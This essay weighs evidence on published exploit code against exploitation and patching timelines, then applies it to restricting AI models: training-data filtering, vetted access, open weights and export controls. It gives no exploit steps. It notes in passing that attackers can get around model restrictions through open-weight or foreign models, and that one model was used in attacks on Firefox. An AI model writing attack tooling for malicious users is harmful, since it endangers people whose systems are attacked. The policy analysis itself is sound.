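Patrick Fussell, who leads attack simulation at IBM's security group X-Force, writes that ransomware operations have used common tools for controlling hijacked machines. State hackers adopted Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows computers, almost as soon as it was released. Fussell gives no figures, and the examples do not show how much harder the attacks would have been without the tools.

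### Attacks after exploit code appears

Researchers can measure the effect of published exploit code more easily, because they can date its release and compare flaws with and without it. The largest analysis here is volume 7 of *Prioritization to Prediction*, a 2021 report from Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first. Kenna commissioned the Cyentia Institute to analyse nearly 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and patching records from almost 500 organisations. The report counts both proofs of concept and finished exploits as exploit code.

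Out of every 1,000 flaws, about 65 had published exploit code, and attackers exploited 13 of those (20%). They also exploited 24 of the 935 flaws without known public code (under 3%).

Most flaws that attackers used had no public exploit code, so attackers can often do without it. But flaws with public code attracted nearly 15 times as much attack activity and affected six times as many organisations, so they accounted for about nine tenths of all recorded activity. This is what one would expect if a few skilled groups wrote their own exploits and many others copied published ones, although the data do not identify the attackers.

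Some of the difference would exist even if nobody published exploits, because an easily exploited flaw in popular software attracts both researchers and criminals. Kenna Security also compared only flaws that let an outsider run code, and found that the gap in activity grew to nearly 30 times. That comparison accounts for some differences in the type of flaw, but not for how many people use the software.

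The first volume of the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction* reports that detected attacks rose fivefold when exploit code came out. But half of all exploits were published within two weeks of the flaw's announcement, so the announcement itself may explain part of the increase.

#### Whether defenders patch faster

Kenna Security found that organisations fixed flaws more slowly when exploit code came out before the patch than when the patch came first, taking 63 days instead of 53. Attacks also happened 98 days earlier on average. The comparison therefore showed no sign of the faster fixes that might have made the extra attacks worth it. The 98-day figure is less precise than it sounds, because the gap widens the longer the flaws are tracked. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* had earlier put it at 47 days.

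Attacks probably did begin earlier, rather than public code only helping security products to recognise them. If better recognition were the explanation, many detections should have come on the day the products became able to recognise an exploit, but less than 0.2% of the recorded activity came on that day. The products also tended to gain this ability later when the exploit preceded the patch.

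The report goes too far in saying it ruled out every other explanation for the earlier attacks. Researchers may publish an exploit before the patch because attacks have already begun, or because the software's maker is slow to respond. A slow maker could also explain the slower repairs. The evidence against the claim that early publication speeds up patching is stronger, since repairs were slower on all three of the report's measures when exploits were published early.

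The results support delaying publication more clearly than banning it. The sixth volume reports that organisations fix half of the affected machines in about a month after a patch comes out, while attacks take two and a half months to reach half their peak. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, gives users an extra 30 days to patch before it publishes full details. That is long enough to fix half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products, which takes about 22 days. It would do little for Linux or SAP software, where fixing half takes about 900 days.

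These figures cover only patching and attacks, so they leave out what defenders gain from using public exploits to test their systems or train staff.

### Researchers who publish less

Fussell has generally thought that sharing attack techniques among professionals does more good than harm. Applying a published technique used to take skill, and defenders could prepare while attackers learned it. IBM's article argues that AI models shorten that time because they learn from public research and turn it into something a beginner can use.

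Fussell therefore expects researchers to keep publishing the basics but to share their newest techniques only in invitation-only groups. Some conference speakers already describe a technique without releasing the code, and some toolmakers give early versions only to people they know. Fussell expects this to hurt newcomers, who will no longer find the best material through a search engine. Security vendors that use public research to build detection tools would have to pay more for private partnerships. Professionals inside the groups would get information earlier, and their techniques would work for longer.

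Fussell is in the group that would gain, and gives examples of work that researchers have stopped publishing but no count. If the prediction is right, the effect would be like filtering the training data of every future model, except that defenders couldn't read the research either. A developer that filtered attack research out of its training data might give researchers less reason to withhold it. This would work only if other developers did the same, including those that publish their models' weights.

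### How far the comparison goes

A law against hacking tools mainly deters people who want to obey it, and the tools themselves remain available. In Germany, researchers deleted their code while criminals could still download the same tools elsewhere. Blocking hacking requests to a model, or removing the skill from it, affects everyone who uses that model, including people who don't care about the law. The German case is therefore poor evidence that restricting a model would leave attackers unaffected. It is closer to a company forbidding its analysts to use open-weight models that criminals run freely.

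The comparison also depends on whether people can copy the tool. An open-weight model resembles Metasploit, because nobody can recall the copies. Cobalt Strike shows how screening customers can fail when someone can crack the program and pass it on. Vetted users of a hosted AI model never receive the weights, so the developer can still close a misused account.

Like vetted access, the Wassenaar exemptions are meant to separate legitimate users from others. They could restore what defenders had lost because the tools and knowledge still existed. An exemption would not help a defender whose model had never learned the skill. But legal uncertainty led some researchers to give up more than the law required, whereas users can at least see which requests a filter refuses.

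CEPA, a think tank, argues that misapplied export controls spur foreign competition. Limits that developers set themselves could have the same effect. Customers who could not use Anthropic's models during the June 2026 export order had a reason to try Chinese ones. If restrictions bring foreign developers more customers and money, the foreign models that attackers can use instead may also improve faster.

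The figures on exploit code are harder to apply to AI. A published exploit is available to every attacker at once, but one that a model writes privately for a defender is not, so the case for delaying publication doesn't justify withholding exploit-writing models from vetted defenders. But an attacker with a capable model no longer has to wait for a researcher to publish an exploit, as GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. If many attackers can do the same, they may start targeting flaws without published exploits in the way they used to target only those with public code.
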